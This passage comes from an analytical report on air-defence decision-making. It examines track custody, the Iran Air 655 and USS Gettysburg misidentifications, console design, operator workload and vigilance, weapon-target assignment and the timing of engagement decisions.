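| 8 s | 640 m | 0.64 | 53% | 74% |
| 10 s | 1,000 m | 1.57 | 21% | 50% |

The radius grows with the square of the time, so the area grows with the fourth power of the time. If the gap in tracking is five times as long, the expected number of other objects that could be mistaken for the target is 625 times as high. This is why custody looks safe for several seconds and then quickly becomes unreliable.

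A real tracker should do better than a random pick, because it can compare speed, heading and echo strength. However, an error of 10 metres per second in its speed estimate adds another 100 metres of position error over ten seconds. Friendly aircraft also fly in formation, so rivals tend to cluster where they cause the most confusion. Half an object per square kilometre is a very crowded sky, closer to a mass drone attack than to an air route. At a hundredth of that density, there is still a 98% chance of no rival after a ten-second gap. A simple timer would therefore be a poor guide to whether custody has broken, because the risk also depends on density.

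Confidence in a target's identity should fall as confidence in custody falls, because the evidence for that identity applies only to the original object. Suppose an operator was 95% sure before the gap that the object was hostile, and that one in ten of the other objects nearby is hostile. After ten seconds there is about a 50% chance that the track still follows the original object. The probability that it now follows something hostile is roughly 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10, or 53%.

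That drop can reverse a decision, because it cuts the odds that the track is hostile, *p*/(1 − *p*), from 19 to about 1.1. A commander who thinks that killing a friend is five times as bad as letting an attacker through needs odds above five, and so should be willing to fire before the gap but not after it.

Confidence should then stay low until there is new evidence of the target's identity. Smooth tracking does not provide it, because ten good echoes after the gap show precisely where the object is but little about which of the two aircraft came out from behind the ridge. A new IFF reply or a visual sighting would be stronger evidence.

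Resetting the label to "unknown" at every break discards useful information and can endanger friendly forces, although it is simpler. A "weapons free" order permits fire at any target not identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft that loses its label could be attacked.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. About seven minutes after its radar first detected the airliner, the Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), draws on the ship's data tapes as well as testimony, so it can compare the computer's data with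 what the crew believed.

The computer tracked the right object throughout. Its tapes show a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a single IFF reply, code 6760 in Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use. The crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and in the last minute several of them thought it was descending towards the ship.

The F-14 label came from a human matching error outside the tracker. An identification operator selected the airliner's track as the plane left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His separate IFF readout showed replies only from a set distance, and that setting did not move with the track, so the readout still covered the airfield as the airliner's symbol moved towards the ship. A reply in Mode II, a military mode, then appeared with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and the operator reported a possible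 F-14 to all stations. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, helped by weather that carried radio signals unusually far that day. The Aegis computer, which ties its own IFF data to track numbers, never attached that reply to the airliner.

A better-known explanation concerns a track number. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate Sides reported it as 4131. The Vincennes's computer matched both numbers to one object, kept 4131 and signalled the network to drop 4474. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history command, writes in *The Fog of War* that the captain, William Rogers, later asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. By then the number belonged to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which was descending at that speed.

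The official inquiry supports part of this story. Its timeline records the change of track number from 4474 to 4131 at 06:48 UTC. At 06:51 the British destroyer Manchester joined the network and reported a different aircraft, a friendly strike aircraft 100 to 120 miles to the south-east, as 4474. During the next minute, about two minutes before the Vincennes launched its missiles, one of its operators called up 4474 for five seconds. The operator would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

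The timeline does not include the captain's question or the answer. This is only weak evidence that the exchange did not happen, because investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two main advisers did at their consoles. The inquiry says that no "track crossover" occurred, but it uses the term to mean two aircraft sharing the number 4131, which is a different fault from the one Cox describes.

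The recorded speeds give Cox's version some support. Two crew members remembered the target flying at 445 or 450 knots, and the ship's report that day gave 445. On the tapes, the airliner never exceeded 385 knots before the missiles hit, while the distant jet was flying at 448. The altitudes fit less well. Several of the crew remembered about 7,800 feet, far below the jet's 11,900, and Fogarty matched one such memory to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the first hit. He also suggested that the crewman who kept calling out a falling altitude may have misread his display, or called out the shrinking range, which others took for altitude. It is well established that the number was reused, but plausible and unproven that this misled the captain.

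The importance of the false F-14 label is also disputed. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the inquiry that the label was not critical. He wrote that without it the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. Local orders gave that kind of label to every track that originated in Iran. But General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the air-defence team was convinced from the moment of the F-14 report, even though the military reply never reappeared. The evidence seems to fit Crist's account better. The F-14 label stayed even after an officer stood and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it.

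According to Cox, the captain of the Sides saw a gradual climb and no fighter radar, and correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the more advanced cruiser had better information. He had heard that the Vincennes was calling the track an F-14, but he could not tell from the label alone that it was based on one doubtful reply.

### USS Gettysburg

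In the 1988 Vincennes case, a stray IFF reply led the crew to identify an airliner as hostile. In 2024, another Aegis cruiser fired at American jets that had lost their friendly identification.

The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen was attacking ships with drones and missiles. On the night of 21 December 2024 (already the 22nd locally), the group's jets were returning from strikes and from hunting Houthi drones. According to Air Force Times's account of the Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire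 at it.

A returning jet can show that it is friendly in several ways. It reports its own position and identity over Link 16, its transponder answers IFF queries, and it appears in the carrier's flight plan. All three had weakened. Link 16 performance on the Gettysburg had been poor for weeks, and the link failed altogether from about six until just after nine that evening. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of intermittent IFF faults, including stale replies on the display, missing replies in the encrypted Mode 5, and replies that did not match the tracks on the network through which ships pool radar data. The watchstanders did not know that IFF was not working, so the absence of a friendly reply seemed to them to be evidence about the aircraft rather than a fault in their own equipment.

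Other sources of custody were also weak. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was having problems too. On the Gettysburg, observers believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared as "unknown". The crew then mistook at least one of them for an anti-ship cruise missile. It is unclear from press accounts of the heavily redacted investigation exactly how "unknown" became "missile", but they contain no indication that the tracker swapped two objects. The friendly identity seems to have lapsed because nothing was renewing it. The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed removed the most obvious innocent explanation for an approaching track.

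At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a supposed missile, and someone said on a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain then gave no order to break off, hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. A faster order would probably have come too late for the first jet, but it might have helped the second, which came under fire about a minute later, and would have protected the third.

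The Navy held the crew responsible despite the problems with its equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the decision hard enough. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

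These findings are fair, but the equipment also mattered. A senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. Better training would have made the crew more suspicious of an unknown track near a carrier that was recovering aircraft, but they still could not have known which of that night's IFF displays were stale.

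### What the console should show

On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" was displayed without the time or evidence behind it. A console that showed the age and source of each identity might have read "F-14: one military IFF reply, four minutes ago. Civil reply: current." The age must be counted from when the evidence was obtained. If it restarts whenever another unit passes the label along, an old identity will look new. The source matters because different kinds of evidence fail in different ways. An encrypted IFF reply is hard to fake, while a label based on route and height can fit the wrong aircraft.

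The console should also mark breaks in custody, showing how long each gap lasted and how many other objects could have taken over the track. It should mark changes of track number too. The label "4131, formerly 4474" would have stayed useful for several minutes, and an operator who typed 4474 should have received a warning that the number had recently belonged to a different object. Better still, the network could avoid reassigning a number while people might still be saying it aloud.

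A display should show whether a sensor is working next to any track identity that depends on it. "No IFF reply" and "IFF not working" call for opposite conclusions, but they looked alike on the Gettysburg. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a milder form of the problem, because nobody had loaded the codes for one IFF mode. A display that read "not checked in this mode" would have kept the crew from treating the lack of a reply as a complete answer.

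Some of these ideas date from 1988, when the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry recommended studying how to make the IFF readout follow the selected track and reconsidering the large screens so that they could display altitude. Crowe suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" and putting the vital data in one place, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays.

Operators may not read accurate data on their screens. On the Vincennes, the captain's chief air-defence adviser had a readout directly in front of him that showed the airliner climbing, but Crist noted that the adviser never checked it against the shouted reports of a descent. This is a reason to have the console do more than display data. If custody has broken since the last identification, or the evidence is older than a limit commanders set in advance, the console would require fresh identification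 before accepting an authorisation to fire.

A fresh identification check has to add evidence that the computer has not already used. The Tornado's crew died after the battery repeated an IFF check whose result the computer had already counted. On the Gettysburg, calling the carrier to ask whether any jets were still waiting to land might have been a useful check. On training, Bode and Watts argue that operators must understand a system's known weaknesses, including how it misclassifies tracks. An operator who knows why the computer chose a label can more easily find independent evidence to check it.

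Requiring a fresh identity check after a break in custody takes time. During a ten-second check, an aircraft approaching at 200 metres per second covers two kilometres. That delay is acceptable when the aircraft is 40 kilometres away but may be fatal when it is three. Operators therefore need an override for close threats, and the log should record that they fired without a fresh check. An enemy could also jam sensors to break custody and slow the defenders down. But jamming can also cause swapped identities, and a console that ignored the breaks would hide those swaps.

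Such displays can add work for operators who already have too much. Suppose a console holds 40 tracks and each has a short gap once a minute. A warning for every gap would mean one every 1.5 seconds, and the crew would soon learn to dismiss them all. Now suppose that only one gap in ten is long enough to put the track's identity in real doubt, and that the system has assigned weapons to five of the 40 tracks. If the console interrupts the operator only for the long gaps on those five tracks, warnings will come about once every two minutes. For the other tracks, a fading label could show the same information without requiring a response.

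The machine can also do some of the checking. On the day of the Iran Air shootdown, the Vincennes was already querying tracks by IFF automatically every minute. A modern system could send an extra query as soon as custody broke and involve the operator only if the answer was missing or contradictory. Only trials with operators can establish whether tired crews would notice a fading label, and a poor design could make matters worse. But without the warnings, the operator still has to check old identities and does not know which of the 40 tracks need it.

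Equipment faults need a different kind of warning. A broken IFF interrogator puts every identity that depends on it in doubt, so 40 separate alerts would be useless. One notice that stays on the screen until someone repairs the fault would be enough, and the next watch would see it too.

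## Cognitive overload and underload at the console

An operator with one doubtful track can look up its history, query IFF again and call a neighbouring unit, but with ten may manage only a glance at each. *Workload* is the demand a task makes on a person's attention, memory and time, relative to what that person has. *Cognitive overload* occurs when the demand exceeds what the person has, and the operator then skips checks, decides late or forgets tracks.

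*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. On the Vincennes, the captain's air-defence adviser failed at the first level when he did not check his altitude readout. The Gettysburg's watchstanders failed at the second when they misread the missing IFF replies. Overload and boredom can each cause either failure, so poor situation awareness does not prove that an operator had too much to do.

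Stress, fatigue and poor training are distinct from overload, although all three make it more likely. Stress is the reaction of mind and body to threat or pressure, and fatigue is the loss of capacity after long effort or too little sleep. Ten tracks that need 20 seconds each will overload even a calm, rested expert who has only 100 seconds. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only one track to judge, so misleading evidence and poor training explain that mistake better than overload does.

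### Measuring workload

The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) reports that researchers had by then published several thousand studies of mental workload. Researchers still use several measures together because no single measure captures all of it.

The best-known workload questionnaire is NASA-TLX, which dates from the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers combine the six ratings into one score, usually out of 100. The score reflects effort that observers can't see, but people give the ratings afterwards and for the whole session. An hour of steady, moderate work could therefore get the same score as 55 quiet minutes followed by five minutes of overload.

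Researchers can look for spare capacity during the session by adding a secondary task, such as answering questions on a chat line. If the answers become slow or careless, the main task is probably taking up more of the operator's attention. However, the extra task adds to the load, and its results mean little if the operator ignores it or neglects the main task for it.

Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity give a continuous indication of workload without interrupting the operator. However, light also affects pupil size and fear affects heart rate, so a frightened operator with one track can produce readings much like those of a calm operator with ten.

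The last common measure is *utilisation*, the share of time the operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance was significantly worse above 70%. Utilisation is easy to calculate from a log of mouse clicks, but the log doesn't show whether an operator is thinking hard or daydreaming. Watching also counts as idle time, although Grier (2003) reports that vigilance tasks, in which people watch for rare signals, impose a substantial mental workload and can be highly stressful. An operator who has touched nothing for half an hour may therefore have a utilisation near 0% but report a high workload on the questionnaire.

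### How many decisions fit into a minute

The simplest model of capacity multiplies two numbers:

occupied share = decisions per minute × minutes per decision

If each decision takes 20 seconds, two decisions a minute occupy 67% of the operator's time, close to the 70% mark, and three occupy all of it.

An operator who spends 20 seconds on each track and receives two a minute is occupied 67% of the time. No track has to wait if they arrive exactly 30 seconds apart, but if two arrive together, the second waits 20 seconds, even if the previous minute was empty, because the operator cannot save up idle time. Delays carry over to later tracks. As the occupied share rises, there are fewer gaps in which to clear a backlog, so queues form well before the operator is fully occupied.

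Queueing theory gives the size of the effect. If tracks arrive at random and independently of one another, and each takes exactly *s* seconds, the average wait before the operator starts on a track is *us*/2(1 − *u*), where *u* is the occupied share. With 20-second decisions, that gives:

| Decisions per minute | Occupied share | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 5 s |
| 1.5 | 50% | 10 s |
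| 2 | 67% | 20 s |
| 2.7 | 90% | 90 s |
| 3 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 2 to 2.7 decisions a minute adds about a third to the work and makes the average wait four and a half times as long. If some decisions take much longer than others, the waits are longer still.

Sending drones in a group makes their arrivals as uneven as possible. If six appear at once, the operator reaches the last one after 100 seconds, even if the rest of the hour is empty. Whether 100 seconds is too long depends on each target's deadline.

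The model also overestimates the operator's capacity, because it assumes that every decision takes 20 seconds however long the queue is. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact*, found that busier operators took longer to turn their attention to vehicles that needed it, and that their simulation predicted performance better when it included this delay. An operator who spent five seconds on each track could get through twelve a minute, but probably by skipping the checks that make the decision worthwhile. A capacity figure is therefore of little use unless it specifies a minimum standard for each decision.

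### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers who study drones and robots ask a related question: how many can one person look after? Their standard estimate is called *fan-out*. Let neglect time be how long a vehicle performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time how long the operator then needs to put it right. The estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

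If each drone can fly unattended for 80 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can control five drones (a fan-out of five), helping the other four while the first flies unattended. Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that this calculation assumes vehicles never queue for help, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, and the operator always attends to the right vehicle.

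Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. If each drone in the example waits 20 seconds for attention, fan-out falls to 80/40 + 1, or three. They then measured the waits. Twelve people, mostly with military or flying experience but none with operational experience of drones, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack enemy air defences. Each person had one of four kinds of computer support:

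- a text table of the schedule
- the same schedule as a coloured timeline
- a timeline that also flagged busy periods and recommended changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13.

Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. These lapses averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue and 82 seconds for waits while the operator worked on the problem. They accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell included the waiting times in the formula for the harder session, estimated capacity fell by 36% in the group with automatic firing and by up to 67% in the other groups.

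The third group had a tool for spotting overload in advance and became fixated on it. They kept rearranging the schedule to remove predicted busy periods, sometimes creating new ones, and lost track of the drones. In the harder session, they left drones queueing significantly longer than the group with automatic firing did.

The percentages are rough because each group had only three people, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. They also inferred a loss of awareness from inactivity, so anyone who was thinking without clicking counted as unaware. The results for automatic firing need particular care because the experiment measured waiting, not whether those operators would have vetoed a bad shot.

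*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared nine experiments in which one person handled between one and 12 vehicles. Where the computer helped with navigation and a person approved its proposals, the maximum was usually four or five. The highest figure, 12, came from a simulation of Tomahawk cruise missiles, which fly themselves, so the operator does little except set goals. In a separate model that penalized missed targets and delays, the best number was two to four, and performance was much worse beyond about five.

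These figures are hard to compare, as the review notes. The experimenters meant different things by "control", mostly judged success by expert opinion, and worked entirely in simulators. Their findings on automation also differ. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, operators who had to approve each action had better awareness and scores than those who could only veto, whereas in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment the group with a veto lost the least capacity. Both results could be right, since automation can reduce waiting while leaving the operator less aware.

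Fan-out, the number of friendly drones one operator can supervise, applies only partly to air defence. A drone that needs help can often circle until the operator is free, but an incoming missile keeps approaching. Fan-out is therefore a poor guide to how many hostile tracks an operator can judge.

### Work that the system creates

Some of an operator's workload is inherent in the job, such as deciding whether a track without an IFF reply is a friend with a broken transponder. The rest exists only because of how the system is built, and it takes up time the operator needs for those decisions.

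An operator who receives two objects a minute and spends 20 seconds on each is busy for 40 seconds of each minute. If half of those objects also appear as duplicate tracks, the operator has three tracks a minute to examine and no time left over. An alarm that repeats every ten seconds and takes two seconds to silence uses another 20% of each minute. Scattered windows and manual re-entry make each decision longer. If the operator spends 12 of the 20 seconds matching a radar track to a camera picture and retyping its coordinates, eight are left for judgement. Without that clerical work, three decisions a minute would take 40% of the operator's time instead of all of it, and tracks would wait less than three seconds on average.

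Bill Edwards's *C-UAS Operations* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a counter-drone operator with several monitors and six or more independent feeds. Radio detections appear on one screen, radar tracks on another and video somewhere else, and any jammer or other countermeasure has its own console. The feeds use different map symbols, alarms and update rates, so she has to work out for herself which radio detection belongs to which radar track. Edwards says she was no longer fighting the drone but the interface.

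This example does not prove that such consoles are typical or that they cause bad decisions. Edwards directs counter-drone work at ENSCO, a company in the field, and says his conclusions come from observing operations rather than from any single study. He writes mainly about American police and local agencies, which usually respond to a drone by finding the pilot and asking them to land it. Still, the mechanism he describes is plausible, and the arithmetic above suggests that it would matter.

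He adds that separate networks, which vendors and agencies often justify as protection against hackers, can prevent the feeds from sharing data in real time. Better software for one sensor does little to solve this problem. If its results still appear on a separate screen, the operator has more information but just as much matching to do.

Some of the work of matching radar with video by hand is useful, because the operator will sometimes notice that the two disagree. If a computer merges them into one symbol and hides the disagreement, the operator has less work but loses this check.

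### Long watches with little to do

For most of a watch, air-defence crews have too little to do. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, where the US Army trained these crews, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley recalls that in 2004, after the Patriot shootdowns, Vane asked how to make crews vigilant at the right moment.

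*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines *vigilance* as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical signals. Research on it began in 1943, when the British asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why trained radar operators on patrol aircraft were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report the occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour watch, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In many later experiments the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

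The evidence is less consistent for displays more complicated than a clock hand, such as a modern console. According to the National Academies, people who monitored three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In other experiments, with six to 36 sources of signals, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cites an experiment in which people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a simulated drone task of about 32 minutes.

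People can miss a signal because they have become less able to tell it from the background, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. In many experiments, the second change explains much of the decline in detection. Wanting more evidence is partly reasonable, since someone who has seen 500 harmless tracks has good reason to expect the next to be harmless. People who train with frequent signals go on to detect more later, even when signals become rare. But an air-defence operator who has learned to expect attacks may also be quicker to mistake a returning friendly jet for an attacker.

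The cause of declining vigilance is still unsettled. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) describes three explanations: watching is demanding and uses up mental resources, watching is dull and lowers arousal, or people gradually decide that their attention is worth more elsewhere. In the paper's experiments, 123 people steered a simulated car for about 12 minutes while responding to targets, and the results gave some support to all three explanations. The explanation matters in practice because a rest would help an exhausted operator more than a bored one, who might do better with something to do.

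*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) tested boredom in four-hour sessions with a drone simulation that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, apparently by looking back at the simulation at regular intervals. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that the simulation needed input 5% of the time and that most participants kept themselves busy for 11%.

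The researchers concluded that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. That seems right for a search mission, where a target will usually still be there when the operator looks back. It is less reassuring for a Patriot crew, because an entire engagement may take place while an operator is looking away.

### The average hour and the worst minute

Automation can reduce a crew's average workload while making its busiest moments harder. Suppose a crew judges 60 tracks an hour by hand at 20 seconds each, which occupies 33% of its time. Software then takes over 54 of them and passes the six hardest to the crew. The crew's average load falls to 7%, but because it has not been following the picture, it now needs 40 seconds for each track.

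If the enemy then starts jamming and four of the hard tracks arrive in the same minute, the new crew has 160 seconds of work to do in 60 seconds, compared with 80 for the old crew. Hard cases are likely to cluster like this because jamming, a failed data link or a mass attack makes many tracks doubtful at the same time.

The result depends on the extra 20 seconds. If the crew could still judge a hard track in 20 seconds, the worst minute would be no worse than before, and it would be better if the software also resolved some of the hard tracks. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people who had to handle each missile, so automation is sometimes the only way to get through the worst minute.

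There are good reasons to expect some extra time, though. Hawley cites considerable evidence that operators who have been out of the loop are slower to detect problems and act on them, and he reads Vane's "minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to regain situation awareness. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, describes two related effects. People lose skills they no longer use, and the better the automation is, the less likely they are to be able to take over when it fails (the "automation conundrum").

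The end of an attack may also be dangerous. According to *Effect of Workload History on Task Performance*, earlier experiments tend to show that performance suffers most after demand has fallen. In air defence, demand may fall just as friendly aircraft are returning.

A commander who sees only the averages may conclude that an automated battery needs fewer or less experienced people. Hawley says the US Army did something like this after the 1991 Gulf War, when it reduced the experience and training of Patriot crews. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

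## Recommending a weapon while there is still time to decide

A computer can relieve an overloaded crew by working out in seconds which weapon to use on which target. The operator still needs time to judge whether to fire, so the recommendation has to arrive early, when the evidence about the target is often weakest.

### The assignment problem

Finding the best set of pairings is known as the *weapon-target assignment problem*. The computer looks for the plan with the smallest expected loss:

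expected loss = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)^*x*ᵢⱼ

- *i* numbers the targets and *j* numbers the weapons.
- *V*ᵢ is the loss if target *i* gets through.
- *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon *j* stops target *i*.
- *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan assigns weapon *j* to target *i*, and 0 if it does not.
- Π means multiplying over all the weapons, and Σ means adding up over all the targets.

Each weapon can go to only one target, so its *x* values add up to at most 1. The term 1 − *p* is the chance that a weapon fails. Multiplying these chances assumes that weapons fail independently, which is optimistic if the same radar guides all of them.

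Suppose two drones are approaching, the first worth 10 and the second worth 6. Weapon A stops the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. Weapon B's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.3.

| Plan | Loss from first drone | Loss from second drone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on first, B on second | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 6.2 |
| B on first, A on second | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 | 4.3 |
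| Both on first | 10 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Both on second | 10 | 6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.26 | 11.26 |

Using weapon B on the first drone, which is the most dangerous, and weapon A on the second gives an expected loss of 4.3. The more obvious choice of using A, the best weapon, on the first drone gives 6.2, because B is nearly as good as A against that drone but much worse against the second. An operator who sees only "B on first" could reasonably think the computer has made a mistake.

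A greedy method chooses the best option for one target at a time. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (2009) describes most semi-automated systems of its day as greedy and says they fail against several targets at once. Checking every plan instead is impractical, because even ten weapons and ten targets allow ten billion possible assignments. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported that no exact method could solve even a case with 20 weapons and 20 targets. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact methods now handle more than 10,000 of each.

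Those very large cases are static, meaning all the targets are known at the start. In a real attack, new ones keep appearing. Pytlak and colleagues deal with this by planning several stages ahead and replanning as the situation changes.

The values *V* are human judgements that express the planners' priorities among the defended sites as numbers. If the planners in the example had valued the second drone at 2 instead of 6, the best plan would have been to fire both weapons at the first drone, for an expected loss of 2.5. That plan would have left the second drone's target undefended because of a number someone entered weeks earlier, without anyone on shift choosing to do so.

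The formula also assumes that every target is hostile. A friendly aircraft with a high *V* and no IFF reply would be assigned a weapon, so the operator has to determine the aircraft's identity separately.

Finally, the formula includes no penalty for using weapons. The version Pytlak and colleagues start from even requires the plan to use every weapon. But interceptors run out. *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026) cites a Congressional Budget Office analysis which found that by 1 August the United States had used about two-thirds of its stock of certain missile-defence interceptors in the war with Iran. Replacing them could take years.

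Designers can add a penalty for each shot. With a penalty of 4 in the example, the best arrangement using both weapons gives a total of 4.3 + 8, or 12.3. Firing only A at the first drone gives 2 + 6 + 4, or 12, and becomes the better plan. The size of the penalty is another human judgement, and it should rise as the stock shrinks.

### The latest decision time

The *latest decision time* is the last moment when an operator's decision can still produce a useful interception. It comes well before the target arrives, because the weapon needs time to launch and fly.

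Suppose a drone is 6 kilometres from a base and approaching at 50 metres per second. The base's interceptor flies at 100 metres per second, takes 5 seconds to launch and must meet the drone at least 1 kilometre from the base. The drone reaches that point after 100 seconds. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to launch and 10 to fly there, so the operator must give the order within the first 85 seconds. If the operator needs 20 seconds to judge the track, the system must make its recommendation within the first 65.

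Interceptors sometimes miss, so a crew would like to keep time for a second attempt. Its deadline comes from working backwards:

1. The second order must come by second 85.
2. Deciding again takes 10 seconds, so the operator must start by second 75.
3. Assessing the first attempt takes 5 seconds, so the first interception must happen by second 70.
4. At second 70 the drone is 2.5 kilometres away. The interceptor needs 25 seconds to fly there and 5 to launch, so the first order must come by second 40.
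5. The first judgement takes 20 seconds, so the recommendation is due by second 20.

Keeping the second attempt therefore means the recommendation must come 45 seconds earlier. Assessing and deciding again take only 15 of those seconds. The other 30 come from meeting the drone farther out, because the interceptor takes longer to reach that point and the drone gets there sooner.

For a single shot, a faster interceptor adds little decision time. Doubling its speed to 200 metres per second moves the latest decision time from second 85 to second 90, whereas detecting the drone one kilometre farther away adds 20 seconds to every deadline. Brigadier General Matthew Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, likewise told CTC Sentinel (2026) that distant sensors "increase our decision space".

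The deadline is only as accurate as the track. If the drone is actually flying at 60 metres per second, the order has to come by about second 68, and an operator who relied on the original estimate could be 17 seconds late. A countdown on the console should therefore include a margin for error and update when the speed estimate changes.

### Five drones and one operator

Suppose five such drones appear at the same time, each 6 kilometres away, and the computer recommends a weapon for each at second 0. One operator judges them one at a time, taking 20 seconds for each.

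| Drone | Decision made at | Time left before second 85 | Time for a second attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second 20 | 65 s | Yes |
| 2 | Second 40 | 45 s | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| 3 | Second 60 | 25 s | No |
| 4 | Second 80 | 5 s | No |
| 5 | Second 100 | 15 s too late | No |

The fifth decision comes too late even though the operator never pauses and the recommendations are instant. An interceptor ordered at second 100 would meet the drone 500 metres from the base, half the minimum distance.

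The table also assumes that every interceptor hits. If the first one misses, at about second 57, the operator will know by about second 62. Deciding on a second shot then takes until second 72 and delays the decision on the fourth drone until second 92, which is too late. If the operator judges the fourth drone first, there will be no time for the second shot.

Detecting the drones 750 metres farther out would give the operator the missing 15 seconds, and so would adding a second operator. Faster computing wouldn't help, because the recommendations already take no time. If one of the five drones is heading for an empty field, the operator should leave it until last, and the console should sort the tracks by deadline as well as by value to make this easy to see.

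### What an early recommendation costs

An early recommendation allows a second attempt and leaves time for other tracks, but the operator then has to judge a more distant object. In the example, a crew that wants two attempts has to give the order when the drone is still 4 kilometres away, while a crew that accepts one attempt can wait until the drone is 1.75 kilometres away, where a camera will show much more.

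Suppose each shot stops its target with probability 0.7, so two shots stop a hostile drone 91% of the time. Suppose also that waiting lets the camera identify the drone with certainty. As before, *L* is the loss from a missed attacker and *F* is the loss from a downed friend.

If the crew is 80% sure early that the track is hostile, ordering the shot early has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.09*L* + 0.2 × 0.91*F*, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.3*L*. Firing early is better only if *F* is less than about 0.9 times *L*, so a crew that thinks killing a friend is at least as bad as letting a drone through should wait. At 98% sure, firing early is better unless *F* is more than 11 times *L*. A crew therefore needs good early identification before it can make much use of a second attempt.

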